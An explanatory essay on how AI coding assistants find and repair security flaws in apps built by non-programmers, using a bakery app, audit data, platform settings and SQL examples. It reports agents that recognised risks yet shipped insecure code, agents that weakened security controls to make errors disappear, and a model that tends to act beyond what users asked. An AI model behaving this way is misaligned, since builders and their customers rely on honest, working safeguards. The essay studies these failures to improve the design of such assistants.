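None of these studies tested how non-programmers respond to a security finding about their own app. The browser studies observed ordinary people making a different decision, and the AI coding studies observed people who could program, apart from Anthropic's testers, whose skills are unknown. The 13.6% and 32% figures therefore don't measure how often non-programmers catch or accept a flaw.

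Non-programmers are almost certainly worse than professionals at spotting a flaw in code, but they may not be worse at answering an assistant's question about one. Somebody who knows that they can't judge the code might defer to the assistant's recommendation more readily than a professional who is confident about MD5. An owner who clicks yes to everything would also protect the customers if the assistant asks "May I close this table to strangers?", but expose them if it asks "Publish anyway?"

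First-hand accounts show that at least some novices publish without a security check. In Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk*, a self-described "baby vibe coder" recalls putting a new feature online, then learning from an AI agent reviewing the code that it had to come down while they worked out whether it had exposed a security problem. The app worked, but nobody had checked whether it was safe before the feature went live. This is one person's story, and the writer did take the agent's warning seriously.

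### Assistants that notice a flaw and leave it

Assistants often build what people ask for without asking a question, giving a warning or offering advice. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) draws on an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The paper infers that when the person does not ask for security, the AI's default behaviour determines what goes into the app.

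Deng and colleagues measured that default in a replay experiment that accompanied their audit. For 70 of the confirmed flaws, they restored the project to how it was just before the flaw appeared, then asked an AI agent for the same feature again without mentioning the security requirement. They repeated each test three times in each of eight configurations, which varied the model, the wording of the request and the agent's built-in instructions. The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs.

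In 90 of those 434 runs, the agent's own record of its work showed that it had recognised the risk. It shipped the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. More security knowledge would not have helped in these runs, because the agent already had what it needed. The other 344 runs are ambiguous, since an agent can fail to mention a risk that it would have recognised if asked.

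A comment in the code can be a reasonable way to leave a job for a programmer, who will see it the next time they open the file, but a builder who never opens the file will miss it. One app in the audit had a login page with a comment postponing the password check until the database had somewhere to store passwords. The comment continued, "For now, just log them in." The app went live with a login that still did not verify passwords. Deng and colleagues traced 50 of their 1,186 confirmed flaws to unfinished work of this kind, and rated 90% of the 50 critical or high in severity.

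Each of the experiment's 560 combinations of flaw and configuration was also run three times under identical conditions, and in 123 of them the results differed. A baker whose first app is safe therefore can't assume that the same request will produce a safe one next time.

### How much depends on the builder's wording

Five of the eight configurations gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra a request for the same feature and differed only in how that request was written.

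| Request | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, as a non-expert might write it | 54 of 210 (25.7%) |
| The same, plus "write well-structured code" | 48 of 210 (22.9%) |
| The same, plus "review your changes" | 50 of 210 (23.8%) |
| The same, plus "ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11.0%) |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 of 210 (45.7%) |

Programmers call software "production" when real people depend on it. Adding "ready for production" to the request cut the rate by more than half, although the phrase doesn't mention databases, passwords or access rules. The agent evidently could have avoided many of these flaws without the phrase, and took more care when told that the app was meant for real use. A baker who wants to take orders from real customers needs the same care but may not know the phrase. If the assistant waits for it, the customers'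 privacy depends on whether the baker knows to use it.

Asking the agent to review its changes made almost no difference. Copilot users got better results from asking for a second look, but their requests mentioned security, and the request to the agent did not.

The detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate, though most people would probably expect it to be the safest. From the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on their own judgment about security. They advise people not to supply technical details they do not fully understand. The bakery owner might therefore keep customers safer by simply describing the bakery than by copying instructions from a forum or asking another chatbot to make the request sound more professional.

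The researchers wrote all the requests themselves, so the experiment shows how an agent responds to wording, not what bakers type. They chose flaws that had already happened once, so 11% is not the chance that a new app will be insecure. Each set of 210 runs also covers only 70 flaws, so the evidence is thinner than the number of runs suggests. Even so, the drop from 25.7% to 11.0% is large enough to take seriously. Adding "ready for production" did not seem to help when the project's own instructions called for something insecure. The flaw came back in 3 of 12 runs with the phrase and 1 of 12 without it. Those runs involve only four flaws, so the increase may be noise, but it would make sense for an agent to follow a specific insecure instruction over a vague request for quality.

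### Steps the builder never heard about

The builder has to do some of the security work, such as cancelling the bakery's leaked email key. The danger is that the assistant does its part and assumes the builder will do the rest, without ever explaining what the rest is.

Deng and colleagues attributed 72 of the flaws they confirmed to steps that the AI had left to the user, and rated two-thirds of those flaws critical or high. In one case, the AI wrote a feature that saved copies of the database as backup files, but left the user to exclude those files from the code they uploaded to GitHub. The user uploaded everything to a public page, including the backups, which contained email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would probably have known to exclude the backups, but this user may not have known that any files needed to be excluded.

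The 72 cases are about 6% of all the confirmed flaws, but they are only part of what falls to the builder. Another 658, more than half of the total, broke a security rule that the app needed but the request did not state, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a record. The AI did not supply the rule, and the only other person who could have was the builder, who was using an AI to avoid learning such things. Albergotti similarly wrote in 2025 that an AI model might be able to offer guidance, but inexperienced users might not know the right questions to ask.

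A default setting can also leave a decision to the builder without the builder noticing. RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two similar services. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of these tools made an app public unless the user switched it to private. Search engines had indexed many of the apps, so a stranger could find one by chance. If the platform records only that the setting did not change, it cannot distinguish an owner who wanted a public app from one who never noticed the setting.

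### The education app that exposed 18,697 records

In February 2026, the tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an education app that someone had built with Lovable and found 16 flaws, six of them critical. Lovable featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis, and some of the users were probably minors.

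The worst flaw was a backwards login check that blocked people who had logged in and admitted everyone who had not. A stranger could read all the user data, delete accounts, send bulk emails and access students' grade submissions, according to TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users*. (Despite the headline, the article describes no malware.) Khan said that he reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel and that the company closed his ticket without replying.

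Lovable said publicly that every project gets a free security scan before publication and that the developer decides whether to act on its recommendations. That would be a fair answer if the scan had caught the backwards check and described it in words the builder could follow, and the builder had then chosen to publish. Neither article says whether any of this happened.

In 2025, according to Albergotti, one of the Replit employees who had examined Lovable's apps reported that Lovable's own scan checked only whether access controls were switched on, not whether they worked. A backwards login check could pass such a test, though Lovable may well have improved the scan by February 2026. The builder could have dismissed a clear warning, misunderstood a vague one or received none, and the company's answer would be the same in each case. Lovable had also chosen to promote the app, so the builder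 was not the only one who had decided it was fit for public use.

The question of who is responsible came up again in November 2026, after Crissy Field's scan of Lovable projects. Lovable replied that the results reflected a wider problem with how Supabase users set up their databases, Cybernews reports. Supabase leaves configuration to its customers. If both companies are right, responsibility falls on the builder, who may not know that the app has a database. Crissy Field recommends that an expert review the access permissions before an app handles confidential data, but few small businesses, such as bakeries, have an expert to call.

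## Choosing whether to fix, ask, explain or block

Without an expert to consult, the assistant usually has to choose a response by itself. It can settle most cases by working through six questions in order.

1. Is the exposure a mistake, or did the builder mean it? If the builder clearly meant it, the assistant leaves it alone. If it could be either, the assistant asks.
2. Would the repair stop anyone from doing something they are supposed to do? If not, the assistant fixes the flaw and reports the fix. If it might, the assistant first finds out who uses the page or table.
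3. Can the builder easily undo the repair? If so, the assistant can act on weaker evidence. If not, it asks first.
4. Is the app live with real data, and who would be harmed? If strangers can read other people's data right now, the assistant closes the gap and discusses it afterwards. If the app is still offline, there is time to ask, and the assistant can hold back publication until the builder answers. If only the builder stands to lose, the assistant explains the risk and lets the builder decide.
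5. Did the assistant write the faulty code? If so, the builder probably never chose it, which favours a fix. If the builder set it up by hand, the assistant asks.
6. Does the repair need something only the builder can do? Then the assistant does its own part and explains the rest. It blocks publication if the app would harm people without the missing step.

The question about intention comes first because every later decision depends on the answer. An assistant that mistakes the bakery's public menu for a leak could make a careful, reversible, well-tested change that nobody wanted.

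### Telling a mistake from a choice

An assistant often can't tell from the code alone whether something is a security flaw. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that shows any logged-in visitor any invoice whose number they enter. The page leaks private data if each invoice belongs to one customer, but the same code is correct if the invoices are shared documents.

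The assistant therefore has to look at what the builder asked for. The bakery owner wanted customers to browse products without an account, which explains the open menu. Nothing in the request explains why strangers could read other people's orders. The owner also wanted staff to look up their shifts but didn't mention a login, so it's unclear whether the rota should be public.

Even capable reviewers make mistakes when they overlook this kind of evidence. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. His article *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report, produced with Anthropic's Mythos model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. A bakery's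 app has no documentation, but the owner's messages to the assistant can serve the same purpose.

The assistant can also compare a flaw with the rest of the app. An unprotected table among protected ones is probably an oversight. Deng and colleagues traced 110 of their confirmed flaws to protections that the AI had added in one place but not in others. In one app, a new check guarded the newest features but left 11 older entry points open.

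The project's history can be even more informative. The AI introduced another 100 flaws by weakening security controls to get rid of visible errors. In one case, it got around a login service error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code. If the history shows that the assistant opened a table to clear an error, the assistant has little reason to ask whether the owner wanted the table open.

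### What a repair can break

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, distinguish between an app accepting requests it should refuse and refusing legitimate ones. A successful repair stops the reported leak without locking out anyone entitled to access.

Researchers tested how well AI systems could repair 46 real access-control flaws. After each repair, one program tried the attack and another checked whether legitimate users could still do their work. Claude Code passed both tests in 79% of its attempts, and OpenAI's Codex in 77%. Eight models working with simpler tools averaged 66%. Their repairs stopped the attack 72% of the time and kept the legitimate functions working 78% of the time, so a repair can pass either test and fail the other. All of the systems were given a written description of the flaw and how to exploit it, which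 is more than an assistant gets from a one-line finding.

Records of how people use a live app can reveal who would lose access under a stricter rule. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden requests as they reach an app. When its developers tried it with an ordinary web browser, the browser used parts of the app that their prepared tests had missed, and an overly strict rule could have unexpectedly blocked those parts. At the bakery, usage records would likewise show the delivery driver visiting the orders page. The system blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests across three test apps, which suggests that careful rules need not lock people out, though real apps are less tidy than test apps.

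Some platforms decide by the type of repair. According to Bolt.new's *Security belongs in the platform, not in your backlog*, the company's security agent applies "mechanical" fixes automatically and flags "architectural" ones for the builder to review. This rule is easy to apply, but it sorts repairs by size, which is a poor guide to who will notice them. For example, putting the rota behind a login is a small job, but it could leave staff unable to see their shifts. Customers might never notice the bigger job of moving the order form's code from the browser to the server.

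A repair is less risky if the builder can reverse it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the benefit of asking now with the benefit of acting and accepting a correction later. Acting may be better if the assistant is sure enough, or if the user can easily correct a mistake. But the builder has to know about the change and correct it in time. Reopening the rota takes a minute, but it won't help an employee who has already missed Saturday's shift. Deleting customer records is much harder to reverse, so an assistant shouldn't do it unprompted, even to protect the customers.

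### Comparing the costs

When the answers conflict, a rough calculation can help. It is based on the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents: an agent should ask a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking.

A simple version for security findings needs five quantities:

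- p is the chance that the exposure is unintended.
- L is the loss if an unintended exposure stays open.
- W is the loss from wrongly closing something that was meant to be open.
- A is the cost of asking, mainly the builder's time and attention.
- q is the chance that the builder gives a wrong answer and the assistant acts on it.

The expected cost of each choice, meaning its average cost over many similar cases, is then:

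- Fix: (1 − p)W
- Leave: pL
- Ask: A + q(pL + (1 − p)W)

Fixing does harm only when the owner intended the exposure, and leaving it does harm only when they didn't. Asking always adds a loss of A, and a wrong answer still leads to one of these two mistakes.

The numbers below are invented and are in arbitrary units. The rota has the same L as the orders because a stranger who reads the rota learns where a named person will be on Thursday evening.

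| Case | p | L | W | A | q | Fix | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders table | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 95 | 29.6 |
| Menu | 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Staff rota, confusing question | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 50 | 22 |
| Staff rota, clear question | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 4.5 |

For the orders table, the expected loss is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 from fixing it and 0.95 × 100 = 95 from leaving it open. The expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.3 × (95 + 0.25), or about 29.6, nearly all of it from the chance that the owner wrongly says to leave the table open.

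Asking about the orders would be a mistake even if the owner always answered correctly, because the question adds a loss of 1 and could save at most the 0.25 lost by fixing. Asking about the menu would be a mistake for the same reason, since leaving it alone loses only 0.1. For the rota, even the better of the two guesses carries a loss of 20, and a good answer could prevent much of that.

Whether the assistant gets a good answer depends on the question. Asking about the rota costs 1 + 70q, which is less than 20 only when q is below about 0.27. If the question is confusing, closing the page without asking is slightly better. If it is clear, asking has by far the lowest cost. Nobody has measured q for people like the baker, so the assistant's designers would have to test their own questions to find out whether q is below 0.27.

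The formulas also show that fixing has a lower expected loss than leaving when p is greater than W/(L + W). That threshold is about 5% for the orders, 29% for the rota and 91% for the menu, so an assistant needs very little evidence to close the orders table but a great deal to close the menu.

If the owner could reopen a wrongly closed rota before anyone missed a shift, W might fall from 40 to 4. The expected loss would then be 2 for fixing and 3.6 for asking a clear question, so the assistant should close the page and report it. If W stays at 40 but the app is live, the rota remains readable while the assistant waits for an answer. If a tenth of the loss from exposure occurred in that time, the expected loss from asking a clear question would be at most 9.5, still less than the 20 for closing the page outright.

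If the owner does nothing, explaining a problem without fixing it leads to the same loss as leaving it alone. Explaining makes sense when the assistant can't do the repair or when the decision belongs entirely to the owner, as with the bakery's daily takings. Blocking publication prevents the loss for as long as the app stays offline, but it delays the launch. The delay is worthwhile when the assistant needs an answer about other people's data and doesn't have one yet.

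### Why severity is not enough

Security tools usually label findings from low to critical. These labels describe roughly how bad a flaw would be if it were real (L), but not whether the builder meant the exposure or what the repair might break. A platform therefore needs more than the label to decide whether to fix a flaw, ask about it or ignore it. In the example, the orders table and the rota have the same L but need different responses. A minor flaw can also deserve an immediate fix if the repair is certain not to bother anyone.

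The severity labels are not very accurate either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using the company's Mythos Preview model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

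Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap in Anthropic's public list of findings. Among the flaws with two ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that the model judged severity generically, without expert guidance. An assistant that fixed everything with a high rating would be acting on its least reliable estimate and ignoring the builder's intentions.

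### How often AI security reviews are wrong

The value of p depends partly on how often AI reviewers raise false alarms. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (September 2025) describes a test on 11 open-source web apps in which 86% of Claude Code's findings and 82% of Codex's were false. For flaws that let a user reach someone else's records, which are similar to the bakery's flaw, 13 of Claude Code's 59 findings were correct and none of Codex's five were. Three identical searches of one app produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

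The models in that test are now well over a year old, and later results are better but vary a lot. The 90.6% in Anthropic's search implies that fewer than one finding in ten was a false alarm. Garrity questions a similar claim by Anthropic, that 91.4% of findings were real, because the public list contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is a reason for caution, but a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, and another 2,096 were still waiting for a confirmed fix. Stenberg's one in five is lower, but it comes from a handful of findings in code that experts had already searched thoroughly.

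Access control flaws remain difficult to detect reliably. ABSENTIA uses AI agents to check each of an app's entry points in turn, and a second AI model confirmed 51% of its findings. In a sample that one author reviewed without seeing the model's verdicts, the author confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's findings and the model confirmed 50%. ABSENTIA gives most of its findings its highest confidence rating, so an assistant can't simply use that rating as p.

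But the false-alarm rate can exaggerate the danger of fixing too much. Some false alarms concern things that were meant to be open, like the menu, and closing those does harm. Others concern data that something else already protects. In *AI code review has come a long way*, Chaddha and Cao describe a profile page that Claude Code flagged because users might be able to make themselves administrators, though another part of the app already discarded any such attempt. A second safeguard there would have been unnecessary but probably harmless. However, Semgrep found several unnecessary repairs that broke working pages.

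Leaving the orders table open would still be worse than fixing it or asking about it under the 2025 figures. If only 14% of such findings were real and the other numbers stayed the same, the expected loss would be 4.3 for fixing the table, 6.5 for asking and 14 for leaving it open. A clear question would lower the expected loss from asking to 1.9, making it the best choice. When false alarms are common, the assistant should therefore usually check the finding and ask a clearer question rather than ignore it.

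The most useful check is often to try the attack. Chaddha and Cao work for ProjectDiscovery, which sells Neo, a tool that reads an app's code and tests the running app. On three AI-generated apps, Neo found 66 real flaws. Claude Code, using the same AI model to read the code alone, found about 40 and raised 24 more false alarms. The company has an interest in that result, but *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) gives independent support for testing. More than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that it did not.

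At the bakery, the assistant can request the orders table as a visitor who hasn't logged in. If customers' addresses come back, strangers can read them. The same test would show that the rota is open, but not whether the owner wants it to be, so the assistant would still have to ask.

Filtering out doubtful findings also reduces false alarms, but it hides real flaws. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an AI agent on 1,411 real flaws, and the agent dismissed 314 of them (about 22%) as false. It dismissed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker alter a database query and 77% of those involving weak encryption. In a test by the security firm Fluid Attacks, Codex and Claude Code raised almost no false alarms but missed more than 90% of real flaws. The firm's own product raised more false alarms but caught 72% of the flaws.

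Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, saw something similar at Airbnb. They had three AI models review 40 code changes that had each introduced a known flaw. The models' instructions were to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, and to report nothing below 0.7 confidence. The best model caught 52% of the flaws and the worst 18%. When a model missed a flaw, it usually reported nothing, which the researchers think the instructions strongly encouraged. They did not measure false alarms, so the study can't show whether the instructions prevented enough of them to justify the missed flaws.

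A single confidence cutoff like 0.7 may suit a company whose engineers would otherwise get more reports than they could handle. It would suit the bakery badly even if the assistant's confidence were a perfect estimate of p. The cutoff is far too high for the orders table, where fixing is worthwhile when p is above 5%, and too low for the menu, where fixing is worthwhile only when p is above 91%.

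### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas assume that a repair works. If one repair in five left the orders table open and nobody noticed, the expected loss from fixing it would be about 19 instead of 0.25. Asking first wouldn't help, since a "yes" leads to the same repair. After closing the table, the assistant should try to read it as a stranger would.

They also treat each finding separately, although repeated questions wear out the builder's patience. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource shared among an agent's tasks. By the tenth question the baker is probably more annoyed and less careful, so both A and q are higher. Neither W nor L includes the loss of trust if a bad fix leads the owner to switch off the checks.

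Adding L and W hides who bears each loss. Customers bear most of the loss from an open orders table, while the owner bears much of the loss from a wrong fix. The customers never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to give their losses extra weight. Doubling L for the rota, where the staff are exposed, would lower the break-even value of q from about 0.27 to 0.16, so the assistant would need a better question to justify asking instead of closing the page. No formula can supply the right weight, though, and a platform that picks one is making a moral choice on behalf of the people at risk.

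The largest omission is that an assistant makes the same decision in many apps. A baker's wrong answer harms one bakery, but if a platform applies a faulty rule to 100,000 apps and it is wrong in 1% of them, 1,000 apps break at about the same time. Missed flaws can also repeat across apps. *The End of Code Review* (2026) largely favours AI review, but warns that models from the same family may fail to notice the kinds of flaw they tend to write. An attacker who learns of one such flaw can look for it in every app the assistant has built. An average cost per app doesn't show whether failures happen together, so a platform should try a new automatic fix on a few apps before using it everywhere.

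### The bakery's four cases

The email key has no row in the arithmetic because the assistant can do only half the repair. The rota needs a fallback in case the owner doesn't reply. On the invented numbers, closing the rota (20) is better than leaving it open (50).

| Case | What decides it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Orders table | Almost certainly a mistake. It exposes customers' addresses, and the owner can easily reverse the repair | Close it to strangers without asking, check that new orders still arrive, and report the change |
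| Email key | Certainly a mistake, but only the owner can cancel the old key | Move the key to the server, report it, and explain how to cancel and replace the old one. Block any new version that still contains the key |
| Staff rota | It could be a mistake or a choice, and a wrong guess either way is costly | Ask who should be able to see it. Keep the page offline until the owner answers, or close it temporarily if it is already live and no answer comes |
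| Menu | The owner asked for a page that anyone can browse | Leave it readable by everyone, and make sure that only the owner can change it |

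## Fixing without asking first

An assistant still needs some authority to restrict access to the orders table without asking. The owner's request for an ordering app gives it general authority. A builder can give it more specific authority through a standing permission, a setting that allows a class of fixes in advance.

### Opt-in, opt-out or compulsory

With an opt-in setting, the assistant fixes flaws unprompted only after someone turns the setting on. This gives the clearest permission, but it tends to miss the people who most need the fixes. A baker who has never heard of row-level security has little reason to open a page of security settings, and anyone who goes looking for one probably knows about the risk already.

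An opt-out setting protects the baker from the first day, but leaving it on is poor evidence of agreement if the baker never noticed it. The platform can mostly solve this by explaining the setting the first time the assistant fixes something without asking. The report on that fix could add that the assistant will treat similar problems the same way, and show the owner where to change that.

It is better to let the owner turn off unprompted fixes than to make them compulsory, because otherwise nobody could stop a faulty fix. The case for compulsory fixes is that they protect customers, since the owner cannot consent on their behalf to exposing their addresses. The assistant should therefore treat the owner's choice as a request to be asked first, not as permission to leave the database table open. If the owner never answers, the assistant can still hold back publication.

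An opt-out approach therefore seems right for repairs that keep strangers away from private data, provided that the assistant can test them and the builder can undo them. The assistant should still ask before making repairs that change how people use the app, such as putting the rota behind a login.

The permission also has to be specific about what it covers. "Keep my app secure" could cover almost anything, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a tendency to act beyond what users asked, which is a reason to keep the permission narrow. For the bakery, a version that a baker could understand without knowing SQL might read: "The assistant may stop strangers from reading or changing customers' details. It may not delete records, remove pages or change what customers and staff can do. It tells you about every fix."

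### What three platforms allow

Platforms change these settings often. The following describes them as of early December 2026.

Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* lists auto-fix as available on every plan and off by default. A company can require it for all its projects, and otherwise anyone who can edit a project can switch it on or off. When it is on, Lovable looks at up to three recent findings each time the builder asks for a change to the app, and tries to repair them in the same response. Only critical database findings and vulnerable packages qualify. (A package is ready-made code, written by other people, that the app relies on.)

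At the bakery, auto-fix could close the orders table if the check rates the flaw critical. It would not move the email key, because only Lovable's advanced checks look for keys in the code, and auto-fix does not act on their findings. It also does nothing between requests, so the table could stay open for months if the baker is happy with the finished app and doesn't ask for another change.

When Lovable launched the feature in June, it promised that the feature would make only changes that keep the app working (Lovable, 2026). Lovable's *Security view* is more cautious about fixes in general and tells builders to review the changes and test them thoroughly. A baker can't review the changes in much depth but can test them by placing an order.

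Replit's main system for unprompted repairs prepares fixes but doesn't apply them. Replit (2026) introduced it in April for newly discovered flaws in packages. Replit finds the projects that use the package, and its AI agent prepares and tests a patch. The builder then has to apply the patch and republish the app. An administrator has to turn on patch preparation, and a separate setting controls emails about the patches. Both are off by default. If only patch preparation is on, a finished patch could go unapplied for weeks because nobody knows about it. The system doesn't cover the app's own code, so it would not help with the orders table.

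Replit's agent has more freedom while it is still writing. According to Replit's release notes, *August 7, 2026* (2026), an automatic scan now checks the files the agent changes for risky patterns and exposed keys, so the agent can deal with likely problems before it finishes the task. The results do not appear as a separate report in the project's security pane. That seems acceptable for a draft. If the assistant puts the email key in the wrong file and moves it a minute later, before anyone has used the code, the owner loses nothing by not hearing about it. Once the app is live, the assistant needs to report the same move, because somebody may have copied the key.

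Replit turns some of its other protections on for everyone. Replit's *Security concepts* lists a firewall that blocks malicious packages, another that filters web traffic, and encryption. These protections operate outside the app and seldom change what it does, so leaving them on by default is an easy decision. They can't fix the bakery's problem, which is a missing rule inside the app.

Bolt asks for permission once per batch. The builder starts an audit from the publish menu, and Bolt repairs most of what it finds without asking again. It lists the jobs it cannot do, such as changing a setting at the bakery's email provider, under "Needs your action". The builder has to expand a summary in the chat to see what Bolt fixed.

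Bolt's *Security that keeps up with you* describes an even quicker version, in which one button analyses a problem, applies the fix and publishes the app. Bolt argues that most of its builders have no security team and no time to sort through 50 findings. That is fair, and the earlier evidence on ignored warnings supports it. But the button gives the baker no chance to place a test order before the fix is published, so the platform would have to run that test itself.

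### Who pays for the repair

Vercel's *Automated React2Shell vulnerability patching is now available* describes how the company, which hosts websites, responded to a critical flaw in some widely used web software. Vercel prepared upgrades for affected projects, tested each one in an isolated copy, and left the owner to check and accept it.

| Repair | Who starts it | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|
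| Lovable's auto-fix | The assistant | Uses credits |
| Lovable's fix buttons | The builder | Free for the first ten, each of which becomes available again after 24 hours |
| Replit's package patches | The assistant | Same as other work by the agent |
| Bolt's full audit and fixes | The builder | Free, but only on paid plans |
| Vercel's React2Shell upgrades | The assistant | Free |

Lovable charges for automatic fixes, but fixes the builder requests are free, and one free fix can cover every open critical finding and warning in a project. A baker watching the budget would sensibly leave auto-fix off and click the button instead, but customers go unprotected if the baker doesn't click it.

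Customers get most of the benefit from closing the orders table, and some owners will decide against it if they have to pay. Charging the owner is also a little odd when the platform's own assistant left the table open. A platform that earns money from such repairs has less reason to prevent the flaws, even if nobody there intends to profit from them.

Bolt.new covers the expense of free repairs itself, calling it "a cost Bolt eats". This gives the company a good reason to write safer code from the start, but also a reason to keep its audits short. Builders on its free plan get only a check of the database settings and have to ask for any repairs. Spreading the cost of computing across all subscriptions seems better than billing the builder whose app turned out to be leaking. If a platform does charge for repairs, a builder who turns on automatic fixes is also giving it permission to spend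 money, so the setting should include a spending limit. Lovable's maximum of three findings per request limits the bill only indirectly, by limiting the work.

### The precedent of automatic updates

Phones and computers have installed security updates automatically for years. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products, where applicable, to turn on automatic security updates by default. Makers must also notify users about updates, let users postpone them, and provide an easy way to opt out. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features.

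That would be a good description of a standing permission for app builders. Lovable's auto-fix and Replit's package patches would fall short in at least two ways, since both start switched off and both cost money. But the Act almost certainly doesn't cover the bakery's app. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the European Commission's guidance excludes web applications that people reach only through a browser, unless they support the functions of a covered product. If the bakery later sold bread through a phone app that customers install, the Act could cover that app. It might also cover the database behind it, because the Act includes remote data processing that a product needs to work.

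The requirement is not in force yet either. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the date most obligations take effect, although manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026.

Automatic updates improve security, but people often don't understand them, as PC Gamer reports in *Windows 10 study finds automatic updates are effective but confusing*. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) interviewed and surveyed 37 Windows 7 users and compared their answers with logs from their computers. They found that 28 misunderstood what was happening on their computer, and more than half could not manage it the way they intended. The study is small and the software is old, but a bakery owner who has turned on "auto-fix" could easily assume that it covers the email key, and would then be less likely to check.

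*Betrayed By Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash), an interview study of non-expert Windows users, found that people who had suffered from one update frequently refused later ones, including important security updates. Even an unwelcome change to a program's appearance could cause this. The finding supports the Act's rule about keeping security updates separate. Lovable's auto-fix instead repairs security findings in the same response that adds the feature the builder asked for. If a page then breaks, the baker may blame the wrong change.

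In *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (2007), Edwards, Poole and Stoll made the most thorough case against automating security decisions. They thought automation had limits that better technology would not remove, though they did not oppose it altogether.

A rule written in advance for everybody may suit nobody, because the right decision often depends on the situation. One bakery wants its rota open, for example, while another wants it closed. Whoever writes the rule also puts their own values into it, and other people have to live with the result. A Canadian telecoms company, for instance, stopped its subscribers from reaching the website of a telecoms workers' union. An app platform could similarly abuse "security fixes" by moving every app to the platform's own paid login service.

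Their third point is that the more reliably automation works, the less its users learn about what it does, so they are badly prepared for the rare failure. After a year of perfect repairs, the baker may find the orders page empty and not know that the app has access rules. Edwards and colleagues recommend showing people some of how the automation works during ordinary use. A short report such as "Only you and your driver can now read customers' addresses" does that.

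By one standard, imperfect automation is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its failures and users can recognise and correct the mistakes. A spam filter that moves messages to a folder meets this standard, but one that deletes them permanently does not. Automatic database repairs meet it only partly. A baker who takes orders through an app would notice if a repair stopped orders from arriving, but not if it left the database table open to unauthorised access.

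A manufacturer can also test one ordinary software update and send it to millions of identical devices. Replacing a vulnerable package is fairly similar, which may be why Lovable and Replit both automate it. But the database rules for the orders table depend on who works at this bakery and how it takes orders, so the assistant has to write a new repair and test it on this app.

### Repairing the orders table

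Turning on row-level security takes one line of SQL:

```sql
alter table orders enable row level security;
```

Without any rules, this line shuts out customers and staff along with strangers. A customer who tries to order gets an error, but the owner's page gets an empty list, so the owner may think no orders have come in.

The assistant might then add a rule found in many tutorials:

```sql
create policy "Customers see their own orders"
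on orders for select to authenticated
using (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

A policy is one access rule. This one lets signed-in visitors ("authenticated") read ("select") any order whose customer number matches their own account. It would suit a shop where every customer has an account, but the bakery's customers order as guests. Even if the assistant adds a customer number to the table, it will be blank on every guest order, so not even the owner can read those orders. Guests still can't order, because the policy doesn't allow anyone to add a row.

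A repair that works has to start from what each person does. Guests need to add orders without reading them, and the owner and the driver need to read them. The assistant can list the staff in a new table and write the rules around it:

```sql
begin;

create table staff (user_id uuid primary key references auth.users);
alter table staff enable row level security;
grant select on staff to authenticated;

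create policy "Staff see their own entry"
on staff for select to authenticated
using (user_id = auth.uid());

insert into staff
select id from auth.users
where email in ('owner@bakery.example', 'driver@bakery.example');

create policy "Anyone can place an order"
on orders for insert to anon, authenticated
with check (true);

create policy "Staff can read orders"
on orders for select to authenticated
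using (exists (select 1 from staff where user_id = auth.uid()));

alter table orders enable row level security;

commit;
```

"Anon" stands for visitors who haven't signed in. The lines between "begin" and "commit" take effect together or not at all, so the orders table is never closed without the staff rule in place. The staff table needs its own protection, because if the assistant left it open, a stranger could add an account to it and read every order.

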